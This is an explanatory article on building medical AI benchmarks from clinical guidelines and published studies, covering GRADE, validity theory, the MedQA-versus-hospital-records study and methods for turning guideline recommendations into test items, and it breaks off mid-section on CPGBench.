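# Clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies as the basis for benchmarks of medical AI

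## What are clinical guidelines, and why build tests of medical AI on them?

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations for care that a panel of experts writes based on a systematic review of the evidence. Doctors use guidelines to decide when to start a drug, whom to screen for cancer or which test to order first. Medical societies, health ministries and international bodies publish thousands of them. Each recommendation specifies what to do for a defined kind of patient.

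Researchers who test medical AI mostly test large language models, programs that answer in ordinary prose. Until about 2024, most researchers gave these models questions from medical licensing exams. More now take their tasks and correct answers from clinical guidelines, or from the published studies behind the guidelines. Tying a test question, or the answer that counts as correct, to a named guideline or study is called anchoring.

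### From studies to a recommendation

A guideline starts with primary studies, in which researchers collect new data on patients. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign patients at random to a treatment or an alternative, so the two groups should differ in little else. In an observational study, researchers record what happens to patients without choosing their treatment, and the groups may have differed from the start. Before a peer-reviewed journal accepts either kind of study, other specialists criticise the manuscript. Peer review catches some errors, but a sound study can still be too small to settle a question or cover patients unlike the ones a doctor sees.

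This is why researchers write systematic reviews. They fix a question and a search method in advance, look for every study that fits, and judge how much each study's design could have biased its result. If the studies are similar enough, they combine the results in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average. Journals also send systematic reviews to peer review, so "the peer-reviewed literature" includes both single trials and summaries of many trials.

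A guideline panel needs a question precise enough for a review to answer. In *Core GRADE 1*, an overview of the method most panels now follow, Guyatt (2025) recommends framing the question by four elements: the population, the intervention, the comparator and the outcomes. For example, one question in the World Health Organization's 2021 guideline on drugs for high blood pressure, summarized in *Hypertension Pharmacological Treatment in Adults*, was at what blood pressure treatment should start. The population was adults with blood pressure above a given reading, the intervention was a drug that lowers blood pressure, and the comparator was no such drug. The outcomes included death, stroke, heart attack, heart failure and the drugs' side effects.

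The panel then had to rate how far it could trust the answer. It used GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* describes as the most widely used system for the purpose. GRADE users rate the certainty of evidence separately for each outcome, as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means that the true effect very probably lies close to the estimate. Very low certainty means that it is probably quite different. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists five reasons for moving a rating down:

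- risk of bias in the studies
- imprecision, as when few patients had the outcome
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, as when the patients or treatments studied differ from those in the question
- publication bias, the tendency of unwelcome results to stay in a drawer

The rating can rise for three other reasons: the effect is very large, it increases with the dose, or any remaining bias would have hidden it rather than created it.

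The evidence on the WHO's question had moderate to high certainty, but that alone does not amount to a recommendation. A panel may be sure that a drug prevents strokes but unsure whether the benefit is worth a daily pill, a side effect or the cost. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt (2025) describes how panels move from evidence to a recommendation. Panel members weigh benefits against harms and burdens, taking into account the certainty of the evidence and what patients value. They also decide the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most when the decision concerns a whole population. If the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, the panel makes a strong recommendation, which nearly all informed patients should follow. If the balance is closer, the recommendation is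 conditional (some panels call it weak), and reasonable patients may choose differently. When certainty is low, Guyatt allows a strong recommendation only in special circumstances.

The WHO panel made a strong recommendation to start drug treatment in people with confirmed hypertension and a systolic pressure (the upper number) of at least 140 or a diastolic pressure (the lower number) of at least 90. It made only a conditional recommendation to treat people with a systolic pressure of 130 to 139 who had no cardiovascular disease but were at high risk of it, or had diabetes or chronic kidney disease. Both recommendations had a certainty rating of moderate to high.

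Equally certain evidence can lead to recommendations of different strengths. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of stroke by a quarter, and this effect is equally certain in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 200 people would have a stroke in the next ten years without the drug, so it prevents 50 strokes. In the second, 40 would, so it prevents 10, though all 1,000 people still take the pills. If patients think daily treatment is justified only when it prevents at least 20 strokes per 1,000 people, the benefit is large enough in the first group but not in the second.

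Judgement enters a guideline at several points, and panels are open about this. For *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a 2026 set of recommendations on food allergy in children, specialists reached consensus through structured discussion and did not base the strength of a recommendation only on the certainty of the evidence. Two competent panels can therefore read the same trials and recommend different things. Some recommendations also rest on weak evidence, which a careful panel will disclose but cannot strengthen.

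### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each item needs a reference to compare answers against, and the scoring rule turns that comparison into a number.

A program can score multiple-choice questions by checking the system's answers against a key, and the score is the share that match. Open-ended answers take more work to score. Designers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "advises drug treatment" or "asks about pregnancy", and a doctor or a second language model decides which criteria the answer meets. The score is the weight earned as a share of the weight available. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used both methods in MedHELM, a suite of 35 medical benchmarks. Of these, 22 had predefined answer choices and 13 called for free text, which a jury of three language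 models scored.

Exam questions suit the first rule well, which largely explains why they dominate. They already existed in large numbers, experts had agreed on the answers, and a computer could mark thousands of them at almost no cost. Doctors also understood the results because they had sat the same exams. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review from Hallym University in South Korea, found that multiple-choice tests of medical knowledge dominated the field from 2020 to 2024. Of the 39 benchmarks it identified, it classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. Bedi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 64% of evaluations of language models in healthcare covered only licensing exams and diagnostic tasks, while 5% used real patient records.

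The best-known of these benchmarks, MedQA, consists of questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview was answering 96% of them correctly. Once several models score that high, the test barely distinguishes them. Exam scores are also a poor predictor of how a system performs in practice. Designers needed harder and more realistic tasks, but there was no ready-made answer key for them.

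### Four kinds of reference

Suppose a benchmark item describes a 58-year-old woman whose blood pressure has been about 152 over 94 on several visits and who has no other illness. The designer could take the correct answer from any of four sources.

In an **exam key**, the people who wrote the exam mark one of a question's five possible next steps as best. The key is usually a single letter, sometimes with a short explanation.

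Some tests rely on doctors' judgement. Doctors read the system's answer and rate it, or write down beforehand what a good answer would contain. In the largest well-known example, OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, 262 physicians from 26 specialties developed the criteria for 5,000 conversations.

The WHO recommendation applies to this woman because her readings are above 140 and 90. An answer that advises starting a drug rather than waiting another year agrees with the recommendation. This agreement is called guideline adherence.

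A designer can build a benchmark from a **published study**, taking the finding of a trial or review as the correct answer. PubMedQA, an early benchmark of this type, consists of yes/no/maybe questions drawn from the abstracts of research papers. One question might be whether a certain drug reduced strokes in a certain group, which is narrower than the question of what this woman's doctor should do.

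In practice the four overlap. Exam writers and the physicians who write rubrics have read the guidelines, and a guideline is itself the judgement of a group of doctors, though reached after a formal review. But a guideline-based answer is easier to check. A critic can look up the recommendation, the strength the panel gave it, the certainty rating and, if need be, the trials, whereas a critic of an exam key has little to go on beyond the key.

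### Why designers choose guidelines

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents CPGBench, the most ambitious attempt so far to build a benchmark from guidelines. The researchers, who work mainly at Microsoft Research Asia and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, explain why they built it.

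Their first reason is that they see guidelines as the authoritative standard a medical model ought to meet, because expert panels produce them systematically to standardize care and improve outcomes. The choice of documents matters because many kinds of papers are called guidelines. Tan and colleagues collected 6,115 documents from health departments, medical societies and guideline platforms, then used a language model to remove weaker types such as consensus statements and position papers, which often rest on less rigorous evidence. That left 4,792, and they kept the 3,418 from 2015 or later.

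Tan and colleagues also argue that measuring adherence to public guidelines would help earn the trust of clinicians and patients and would give regulators a standard they could use. Methods such as GRADE require a guideline panel to state the strength of each recommendation and the certainty of the evidence behind it, alongside the supporting literature. Their argument is plausible, but it concerns the source of the answers more than the test as a whole, since a designer can still write a bad question about a sound recommendation.

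Guidelines also cover the ordinary decisions of every specialty, such as when to vaccinate, when to refer and which drug to try second, whereas licensing exams test what a new doctor should know. Tan and colleagues extracted 32,155 recommendations from their documents, a little over nine per guideline, covering all 24 specialties that the American Board of Medical Specialties recognises. Earlier guideline-based tests were far smaller. One that they cite had 34 questions, all about osteoarthritis, and another had 70 about British guidance.

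Guideline-based benchmarks can be broad but uneven in their coverage. Pediatrics accounts for 19.4% of the recommendations in CPGBench and nuclear medicine for 0.3%. These shares reflect how many recommendations panels published and were not designed to match how often doctors face each decision. An average over all the items therefore gives more weight to specialties whose panels publish more recommendations.

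### Guidelines and studies in US law

Guidelines and peer-reviewed studies also have a small place in American law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that helps clinicians make decisions, by adding section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The text, available on govinfo, the federal government's publications site, sets four conditions, and a program must meet all of them:

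1. It does not process medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

In the second condition, Congress gave "peer-reviewed clinical studies and clinical practice guidelines" as examples of "medical information".

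The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The agency reads the parenthesis broadly, adding textbooks, approved drug labels and recommendations from government agencies. It also accepts authoritative consensus documents as support for the relevance of information about a patient, so its list is wider than the one Tan and colleagues used. In one example, a program summarizes a radiologist's written findings and adds a diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this program, provided a professional reviews the result. If the same program draws on information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources, it remains under the agency's oversight.

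Section 520(o) has limited relevance to benchmark design, because it sorts software into devices and non-devices and contains no method for testing either. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so it does not help developers of chatbots for patients.

For testing, the FDA has been considering a different reference, the judgement of doctors. In August 2026, it issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models (FDA, 2026). *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that the agency outlined an exam covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and generalizability, followed by some testing in real settings. The agency suggested that the standard to meet could be the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. Comments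 on the paper closed on October 19.

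## What makes a medical benchmark valid, and what can a guideline add?

A guideline can justify the answer that a benchmark counts as correct. But people who read benchmark scores usually want to know something broader, such as whether a system has clinical knowledge or whether a hospital could use it safely. Drawing such a conclusion from a score requires an argument, and a benchmark is valid to the degree that evidence supports that argument.

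Psychologists developed most of the theory of validity because they were the first who had to show what their tests measured. Nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so psychologists infer them from test answers. They call such a hidden ability or trait a construct. "Clinical reasoning" in a language model is also a construct, since researchers can only infer it from the model's answers.

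### How psychologists came to think about validity

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the four kinds of validity that the committee distinguished.

Predictive and concurrent validity both concern how well test scores correlate with an outside outcome, called a criterion. Researchers measure the criterion after the test for predictive validity and at about the same time for concurrent validity. Most writers now call both criterion validity. An employer may not care whether applicants can arrange blocks, but a block test is still useful if it predicts how well they do the job.

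To establish content validity, a test's author defines the universe of possible items and then samples from it systematically. The definition limits how valid the test's content can be, because the author has to accept that universe as a full account of what the test measures.

Construct validity is needed when neither a criterion nor a universe of items adequately defines what a test is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a questionnaire whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough evidence that the questionnaire predicts sweating. A claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because a critic can object that it might measure academic ambition. Scores should correlate with an existing anxiety scale and with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, but not with career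 aims or social class. Psychologists later named these checks convergent validity (agreement with other measures of the same construct) and discriminant validity (little agreement with measures of different constructs).

Cronbach and Meehl also warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. A researcher who checks a test against that rating is comparing one doubtful measure with another. The same problem can arise in tests of medical AI when the criterion is whatever a doctor happened to decide.

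Forty years later Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that there is only one kind of validity, construct validity, and that content and criterion studies both provide evidence for it. In his account, validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and the actions they base on it, not to the test itself. The same benchmark can therefore support one claim and fail to support another. A score on MedQA, which is built from licensing-exam questions, might be decent evidence that a model was trained on a lot of medical text but poor evidence that it can manage a patient.

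Messick described two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, as a test of clinical reasoning would if it had only diagnosis questions. Its scores can also depend on something outside the construct. Messick's example is a reading test on which some pupils score too high because they already know the passage well. Language models are especially prone to this second problem because their training text may include the test questions, which is known as contamination.

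### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane, whose work is on educational testing, turned validation into an argument with a fixed order. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide for people who teach and examine doctors, sets out his four inferences. Applied to a benchmark on high blood pressure, they would run like this:

1. Scoring. The system advises drug treatment for a woman whose pressure is 152 over 94, and the point it earns reflects a good answer.
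2. Generalisation. It earns 80% on these 500 items, so it would earn about 80% on any fair set of items about high blood pressure.
3. Extrapolation. It does well on written items, so it would also advise well about patients in a clinic.
4. Implications. It would advise well in a clinic, so the clinic should let it draft treatment plans.

Each inference needs its own evidence, and the guide recommends spending the most effort on the most doubtful one. For scoring, Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, list evidence such as how the items were written and tried out and how the raters were trained. For generalisation, they list the sampling plan, the number of items and the agreement between raters.

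Testing extrapolation takes a different kind of study, because researchers have to follow the people tested into practice. Some medical schools and licensing bodies use key-features exams, which ask only about the critical decisions in a case. *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making*, a paper on a test of how clinicians diagnose cerebral palsy, cites work by Tamblyn and colleagues on high-stakes exams of this type. Doctors' scores correlated with the rate of complaints to medical regulators and with how well patients kept taking their blood pressure drugs.

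Judging each link separately also keeps strong evidence for one from hiding weak evidence for another. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* does this for a checklist that raters use to score how someone sets up and docks a surgical robot. The yes/no items support the scoring. The use of a working robot and a modest correlation with an established measure of robotic skill partially support extrapolation. The evidence on implications is the weakest. It justifies using the scores to give trainees feedback, but not yet to accredit them.

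### MedQA against hospital records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, applied this theory to medical AI, using MedQA as a test case. They first looked at the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. In 60% of them, researchers tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams, and in the other 40% they used hospital data. The 40% figure is far above the 5% in the estimate that Bedi and colleagues cite, perhaps because Alaa and colleagues counted only heavily cited papers. MedQA was the most common benchmark.

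Licensing exams have a track record with human candidates and have been refined over decades, but Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that they are also a proxy for a language model's readiness. A student who can answer 70% of the questions has usually also spent time on wards, while a model with the same score may have no comparable skill with patients.

To check, they used records from a large academic medical center. They took the correct answer to each MedQA question and classified it as a drug or a diagnosis. They then searched doctors' progress notes for ten patients whose "Assessment and Plan" section mentioned that drug or diagnosis. Each exam question now had ten real cases that called for the same piece of knowledge. They ran the models on the questions and on the cases, and for each model they computed

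α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the matched MedQA question).

If a right answer on MedQA guaranteed a right answer on similar patients, α would be 1. The first three columns of figures below are theirs.

| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Accuracy on real cases | α | Implied accuracy on real cases after a wrong MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
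| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Every model did worse on real cases than on the exam. GPT-4's accuracy fell the most, from 0.71 to 0.28. Even the best model got only 56% of real cases right when it had answered the matching MedQA question correctly. For each model, this rate (α) is not much higher than its overall accuracy on real cases, so Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct clinical one.

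That comparison slightly understates the value of MedQA. If every question counts equally, a model's overall accuracy on real cases is the average of α, its accuracy on cases matched to questions it got right, and its accuracy on cases matched to questions it got wrong, weighted by the share of questions in each group. For PMY MedLlama, 0.36 = 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.09, so it was right on about 45% of the real cases after a correct exam answer and about 9% after a wrong one. Four of the seven models show a gap like this, while GPT-4 shows almost none. MedQA therefore carries some information about which topics a model can handle, though part of the gap may arise because common conditions are easier in both settings.

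MedQA looks much worse when it is used to compare models, which is what people use benchmarks for. If it measured medical knowledge that carries over to patients, the models should rank in roughly the same order on both tests. Instead, PMY MedLlama led on the exam and tied for fourth on real cases, while Llama 3 was second to last on the exam and first on real cases. (The paper's text ranks GPT-4 first on MedQA, but its table gives PMY MedLlama a higher score.) Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two accuracies modest, but for the seven pairs in the table it is about zero, or about 0.2 without GPT-4.

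The experiment tested only seven models, all now old, so its figures don't show how well current systems perform. Alaa and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge some weaknesses. Matching patients by the correct answer may not find similar cases well, because two people with the same diagnosis can present very differently. GPT-4 also often gave no answer to the real notes. If the researchers counted those as errors, its 0.28 partly reflects how often it declined to answer.

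Cronbach and Meehl's warning about criteria applies here too. On real cases, a model's answer counts as correct when it matches the drug or diagnosis in the doctor's note. Suppose a doctor wrote "recheck in a year" for a woman with a blood pressure of 152 over 94. A model that recommended a drug would be marked wrong, even though its answer matches the World Health Organization's recommendation. Cases like this could explain some of the drop in accuracy from exam to clinic, and the study design cannot separate them from the model's mistakes.

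Alaa and colleagues also looked for reasons why MedQA predicts so little. The exam provides answer options, unlike a clinic, and every model's accuracy fell when the researchers increased the number of options. They then used a program to extract the medical concepts from the questions and the notes, based on a standard catalogue of medical vocabulary, and sorted both into 15 clinical situations, such as diagnosis or the management of treatment. Compared with the notes, MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. The real notes also contained far more concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision, whereas exam writers include only what a candidate needs.

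The proposed remedy is to validate benchmarks before using them to compare models. Hospitals could run public benchmarks against their own records and report how well the scores hold up, without releasing patient data. Researchers could then rank benchmarks as well as models.

### How often designers check

Few designers do anything like this. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, drawn from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. The benchmarks covered all subjects, and 29 experts assessed the papers using a common list of questions.

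Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, although reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, even though Bean and colleagues used a lenient standard under which a designer's suggestion that the tasks better captured what users want could count. About a third compared scores with a human baseline, 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most papers a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than chance. The percentages are approximate, because agreement between reviewers was only moderate on a sample of papers that two people read.

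Medical benchmarks do no better. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria, and applies it to 56 medical benchmarks. A language model drafted the scores from each benchmark's papers and websites. Three researchers with experience in clinical informatics then checked the drafts and gave each criterion zero, one or two points.

Chen and colleagues group the criteria into five phases, from design to long-term maintenance. The benchmarks scored lowest in the validity phase, with 49.1% of the available points. They found a convincing analysis of content validity in 30 of the 56 benchmarks, and tasks that closely resembled clinical work in 21. Most designers had not dealt with contamination. One criterion asks for evidence that scores correlate with performance in real clinical use. Only one benchmark had any such data, and the analysis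 was preliminary. The designers of another 28 argued that there should be a correlation but did not test for one.

Chen and colleagues tried to validate MedCheck itself by comparing three benchmarks with 100 clinical cases from the journal JAMA, using three models. The benchmark with the highest MedCheck score had a correlation of 0.995 with the results on the cases, and MedQA, with a middling score, had a correlation of 0.946. These correlations can easily mislead. Any two tests that put three models in the same order tend to correlate highly, and published teaching cases are closer to exam questions than to hospital notes. Both facts could help explain why MedQA's result looks far better here than the one from hospital records. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small for their related analysis of safety, and the same limitation applies here.

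MedCheck also gives a benchmark full points on sources if its designers clearly list authoritative ones, such as clinical guidelines, and explain how they used them. Real clinical performance is a separate criterion, so a benchmark can get full points on sources and none on clinical performance. Using published sources does not by itself ensure a high score. PubMedQA, which is drawn from research abstracts, earned 0.31 of the available points, averaged over the phases on design, technical implementation and validity. HealthBench, which relies on criteria written by physicians, earned 0.75.

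### Do benchmarks of the same ability agree?

Designers who have no outside criterion can still use the convergent and discriminant checks from the anxiety example. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these checks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks of general ability and safety (not the 56 medical benchmarks in MedCheck). They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on output format, which left 48.

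They labelled each benchmark with the concept its designers meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and ranked the models on each one. If the labels reflect what the benchmarks measure, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. For abilities, this was mostly not the case. Rankings agreed about as well between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks as within each group. By contrast, safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly or even ranked the models in opposite directions.

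Desai and colleagues examined benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests to find what best predicted whether two of them would rank models alike. A shared format (multiple choice, free text with one exact answer, or free text graded by a language model) was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared concept. When they divided the benchmarks only by whether a model did the grading, sharing a concept no longer predicted any extra agreement.

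One popular test of social bias shows how this can happen to a single benchmark. Its items describe two people and then ask something the description does not settle, such as which of them is strong, so the correct answer is that it is impossible to tell. A model may pick the man because of a stereotype, or because it reasons carelessly and misses that the description does not settle the question. Models' rankings on this test were more similar to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

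Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are worthless. Better models tend to be better at most things, which alone could make reasoning and knowledge scores move together, and the analysis did not remove this general factor. A concept such as safety may also have several parts whose scores need not agree. None of their labels was medical, but designers of medical benchmarks have the same problem. If models rank the same way on a guideline-based test and on a general knowledge test, the designer has little ground for saying that the guideline-based test measures something special about clinical care.

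### What anchoring can support, link by link

In Kane's chain, a guideline helps most with scoring, because a critic can trace the correct answer back to a recommendation and its evidence. The designer can also use the strength rating the panel gave the recommendation to decide how strictly to mark. The WHO's recommendation to treat the woman at 152 over 94 is strong, so an answer that tells her to wait a year should lose points. The recommendation for a man with diabetes and a systolic pressure of 134 is only conditional, so a designer who marks down an answer that explains the choice and lets him decide is being stricter than the panel.

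For the scoring link to hold, the designer still has to make sure that the item describes a patient whom the recommendation covers, and that the grader judges correctly whether the answer agrees with the recommendation. The results from Desai and colleagues are a reason to worry about the grading, because a model used as a grader can influence the scores whatever the subject of the test. An anchor gives the grader a better text to compare answers with, but does not show that the grader compares them well.

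Guidelines help with generalisation because, unlike exam questions, they provide a list of the whole domain. Cronbach and Meehl asked test authors to define a universe and sample from it. A collection of recommendations, like the 32,155 that Tan and colleagues extracted for CPGBench, comes close to such a universe. A designer can count the recommendations, sample them by specialty or strength, and report what share the test covers.

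How much a guideline can add depends on the construct the benchmark's designer claims to measure. If the construct is guideline adherence, the guideline's recommendations are the right set to sample from, and a fair sample provides most of what validity requires. If it is clinical reasoning or competence as a doctor, the recommendations cover only part of it. Doctors also have to take a history, notice which of a patient's problems is urgent, and decide what to do where no panel has made a recommendation. In Messick's terms, a test made only of recommendations would be too narrow for the larger claim, and adding more items of the same kind would not fix that.

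The comparison Alaa and colleagues made for MedQA could also help correct the list's uneven coverage of specialties. A researcher could compare the conditions and decisions in a hospital's notes with those in the benchmark, then give more weight to the decisions doctors face most often.

Extrapolation to real practice is harder, and it is easy to overstate what guidelines contribute to it. Suppose trials showed that a drug prevents strokes, a panel recommended the drug because of those trials, and a model agrees with the panel. It does not follow that patients who use the model will have fewer strokes, because the trials tested the drug, not advice from a language model. A GRADE panel that found a similar gap in its own evidence would call it indirectness and could lower its certainty rating.

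A written item states that the woman's pressure has been about 152 over 94 on several visits and that she has no other illness, so whoever wrote it has already picked out the relevant facts. In a hospital record, the readings may be spread over two years. One may date from a day when she was in pain, and her medication list may include a drug that raises blood pressure. The system has to work out that the recommendation applies before it can follow it. MedQA's questions were tidy in the same way, and all seven models did worse when they had to work from real notes. Taking the correct answers from a guideline instead of an exam key doesn't remove this difficulty.

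Guidelines could still improve experiments that test models on patient notes. A researcher could take a recommendation, search the records for patients who meet its conditions, and give the model their notes, instead of matching each question to notes that mention the same drug. The model would then be judged against the recommendation, so a doctor's departure from it would no longer count against the model. Doctors would have good reasons for some departures, so a clinician would have to review them. Such a study would show whether a system gives the recommended advice when it has to find the facts itself. Studies of systems in use would be needed to show whether clinicians act on the advice and whether patients do better.

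The last link is the decision, and how much support it needs depends on how the score will be used. Accreditation needs far more support than feedback to trainees, as the case of the surgical robot showed, and the same holds for AI. A guideline-based score can reasonably help a hospital rule systems out. If a system often contradicts strong recommendations when the test item includes all the facts, the hospital has little reason to expect better advice from a cluttered record. A high score supports much less. It may justify paying for a supervised trial of the system, but not letting the system advise patients without one.

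## How is a guideline turned into test items?

A guideline recommendation applies to a kind of patient, so to turn it into a test item, designers have to describe a particular patient and write a question about that patient. They have to supply whatever the guideline leaves out, and they can make mistakes in doing so even when the guideline is sound.

AMEGA (Autonomous Medical Evaluation for Guideline Adherence), an early attempt from 2024, has 20 cases in 13 specialties, with 135 open-ended questions and 1,337 weighted scoring elements. Its content is new so that models could not have memorised it in training. Designers have since tried to produce many more items or to tie each item more closely to its source. Their five main methods differ mostly in who invents the patient and who decides that the recommendation applies.

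### One recommendation, from text to item

Tan and colleagues, who built CPGBench, use a recommendation on screening for sexually transmitted infections as an example in their instructions to a grading model. The panel recommends yearly screening for all sexually active women under 25 and for older women at increased risk, such as those with a new partner, several partners, or a partner who has an infection.

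A designer first splits the recommendation into an action, an interval and a population. The action is a screening test, the interval is a year, and the population is every sexually active woman under 25 and women of 25 or over with at least one risk factor. The designer then invents a patient from one of these two groups, such as a 31-year-old woman with no symptoms who has come for a yearly check-up and started seeing a new partner two months ago. The question is which tests she should have. The reference answer is a yearly screening test, because a new partner puts her at increased risk.

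Small changes to the description change the right answer:

| What the item says about the woman | Answer that fits the recommendation |
|---|---|
| 31, new partner two months ago | Screen yearly |
| 31, same partner for six years, no other risk factor | No yearly screening on this basis |
| 31, nothing about her partners | Ask about her partners first |
| 22, sexually active, nothing about her partners | Screen yearly |

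The most dangerous mistake is to leave the 31-year-old's partners out of the question but keep "screen yearly" as the correct answer. The item then penalizes a system that sensibly asks about her partners and rewards one that tells every woman to have the test. A designer can also lose a condition earlier, when splitting up the guideline text. If only the part about women under 25 is kept, the reference answer for a 31-year-old with a new partner wrongly becomes "no screening needed".

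The World Health Organization's blood pressure recommendation is similarly easy to misapply because it covers only confirmed hypertension. If an item gives a single reading of 152 over 94 instead of readings from several visits, the correct answer is to measure again, not to start a drug.

### Following a decision tree

Many guidelines include flowcharts that lead a doctor from a symptom or diagnosis to a treatment through a series of questions. For *MedDM* (2023), Li, Shi and colleagues collected about 5,000 textbooks, guidelines and consensus documents and used software to find the flowcharts in them. Five graduate students then kept those that began with a disease or symptom, ended with a diagnosis or treatment, and were detailed and easy to follow. That left 1,202 decision trees covering more than 500 diseases. The team wanted a language model to follow the trees while it questioned a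 patient, but the trees also suit a test, since each route describes a type of patient and ends in a correct answer.

*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on cancer care using the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centers that publishes much of its advice as decision trees. Two medical experts chose 17 common cancers and the trees for them. The researchers dropped trees with loops or ambiguous end points, which left 55.

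GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, listed every route from the top of each tree to an end point, and the routes were checked by hand. Language models then wrote a patient case to match each route, which they were given without its end point. Fourteen models of very different sizes were used so that the cases would vary in style. Every item ended with a question about the next step in care. The answer options were all the end points of the same tree, and the correct one was the end point of the route used to write the case. This produced 16,000 questions.

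Checking all 16,000 questions by hand would have been expensive, so six people scored 500 of them from 1 to 5 on five clinical criteria, such as whether the patient was plausible and whether the marked answer was accurate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these scores and used it to rate the other 15,500. Four larger models scored all the questions on five general criteria, such as clarity. A question was kept if each of its ten scores was above 2 and their average was above 3. This left 7,747 questions, a little under half.

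This filter is weaker than it sounds. Li and colleagues call the six raters medical experts, but an appendix lists one third-year medical student and five people in fields such as stem cell biology, epidemiology and statistical genetics, all aged 24 to 28. None is listed as a practising doctor. The trained model's predictions were typically off by about half a point. A question could also pass if its answer scored just above 2 for accuracy, and the raters' instructions define a 2 as "Technically possible but incorrect".

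The paper's main example shows the kind of item that can get through such a process. A 32-year-old man has a rare leukemia that has come back, and treatment has brought it under control again. The guideline's next step depends on whether he can have a stem cell transplant. He cannot, so the answer is six cycles of arsenic trioxide. Three of the five options include a transplant, and a doctor would have good reason to choose one of them if the item did not rule a transplant out.

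But the case description also says, just before the question about what to give, that the plan is to give arsenic trioxide for six cycles, so a reader who knows no medicine could find the answer. The patient's treatment also departs from the guideline, which, according to the researchers, treats this kind of relapse with a regimen based on arsenic trioxide. The man in the item received one based on a different class of drug. The options overlap too: one is a clinical trial, another is a transplant from a donor, and a third is either of these. The paper's other worked example, about a boy with bone cancer, also gives away its answer. The question is whether doctors should consider irradiating his lungs, and the correct option is to consider it.

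Decision trees keep the order of decisions and the conditions at each branch. They also supply plausible wrong answers, because the guideline recommends each of them for other patients. However, the multiple-choice format hides a system's failure to ask for missing facts. The researchers also ruled out loops, which makes the trees simpler than real cancer care, where doctors often treat, scan and return to an earlier decision.

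### Taking recommendations one at a time

Most guidelines have no usable decision tree, but all of them have recommendations. Tan and colleagues made each of the 32,155 recommendations in CPGBench into a separate item, using language models for nearly all the work. GPT-4o copied every recommendation from each document and recorded its strength, level of evidence, kind of patient, action and goal. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a conversation between a patient and a doctor who applies the recommendation, in English, German or Chinese depending on the source.

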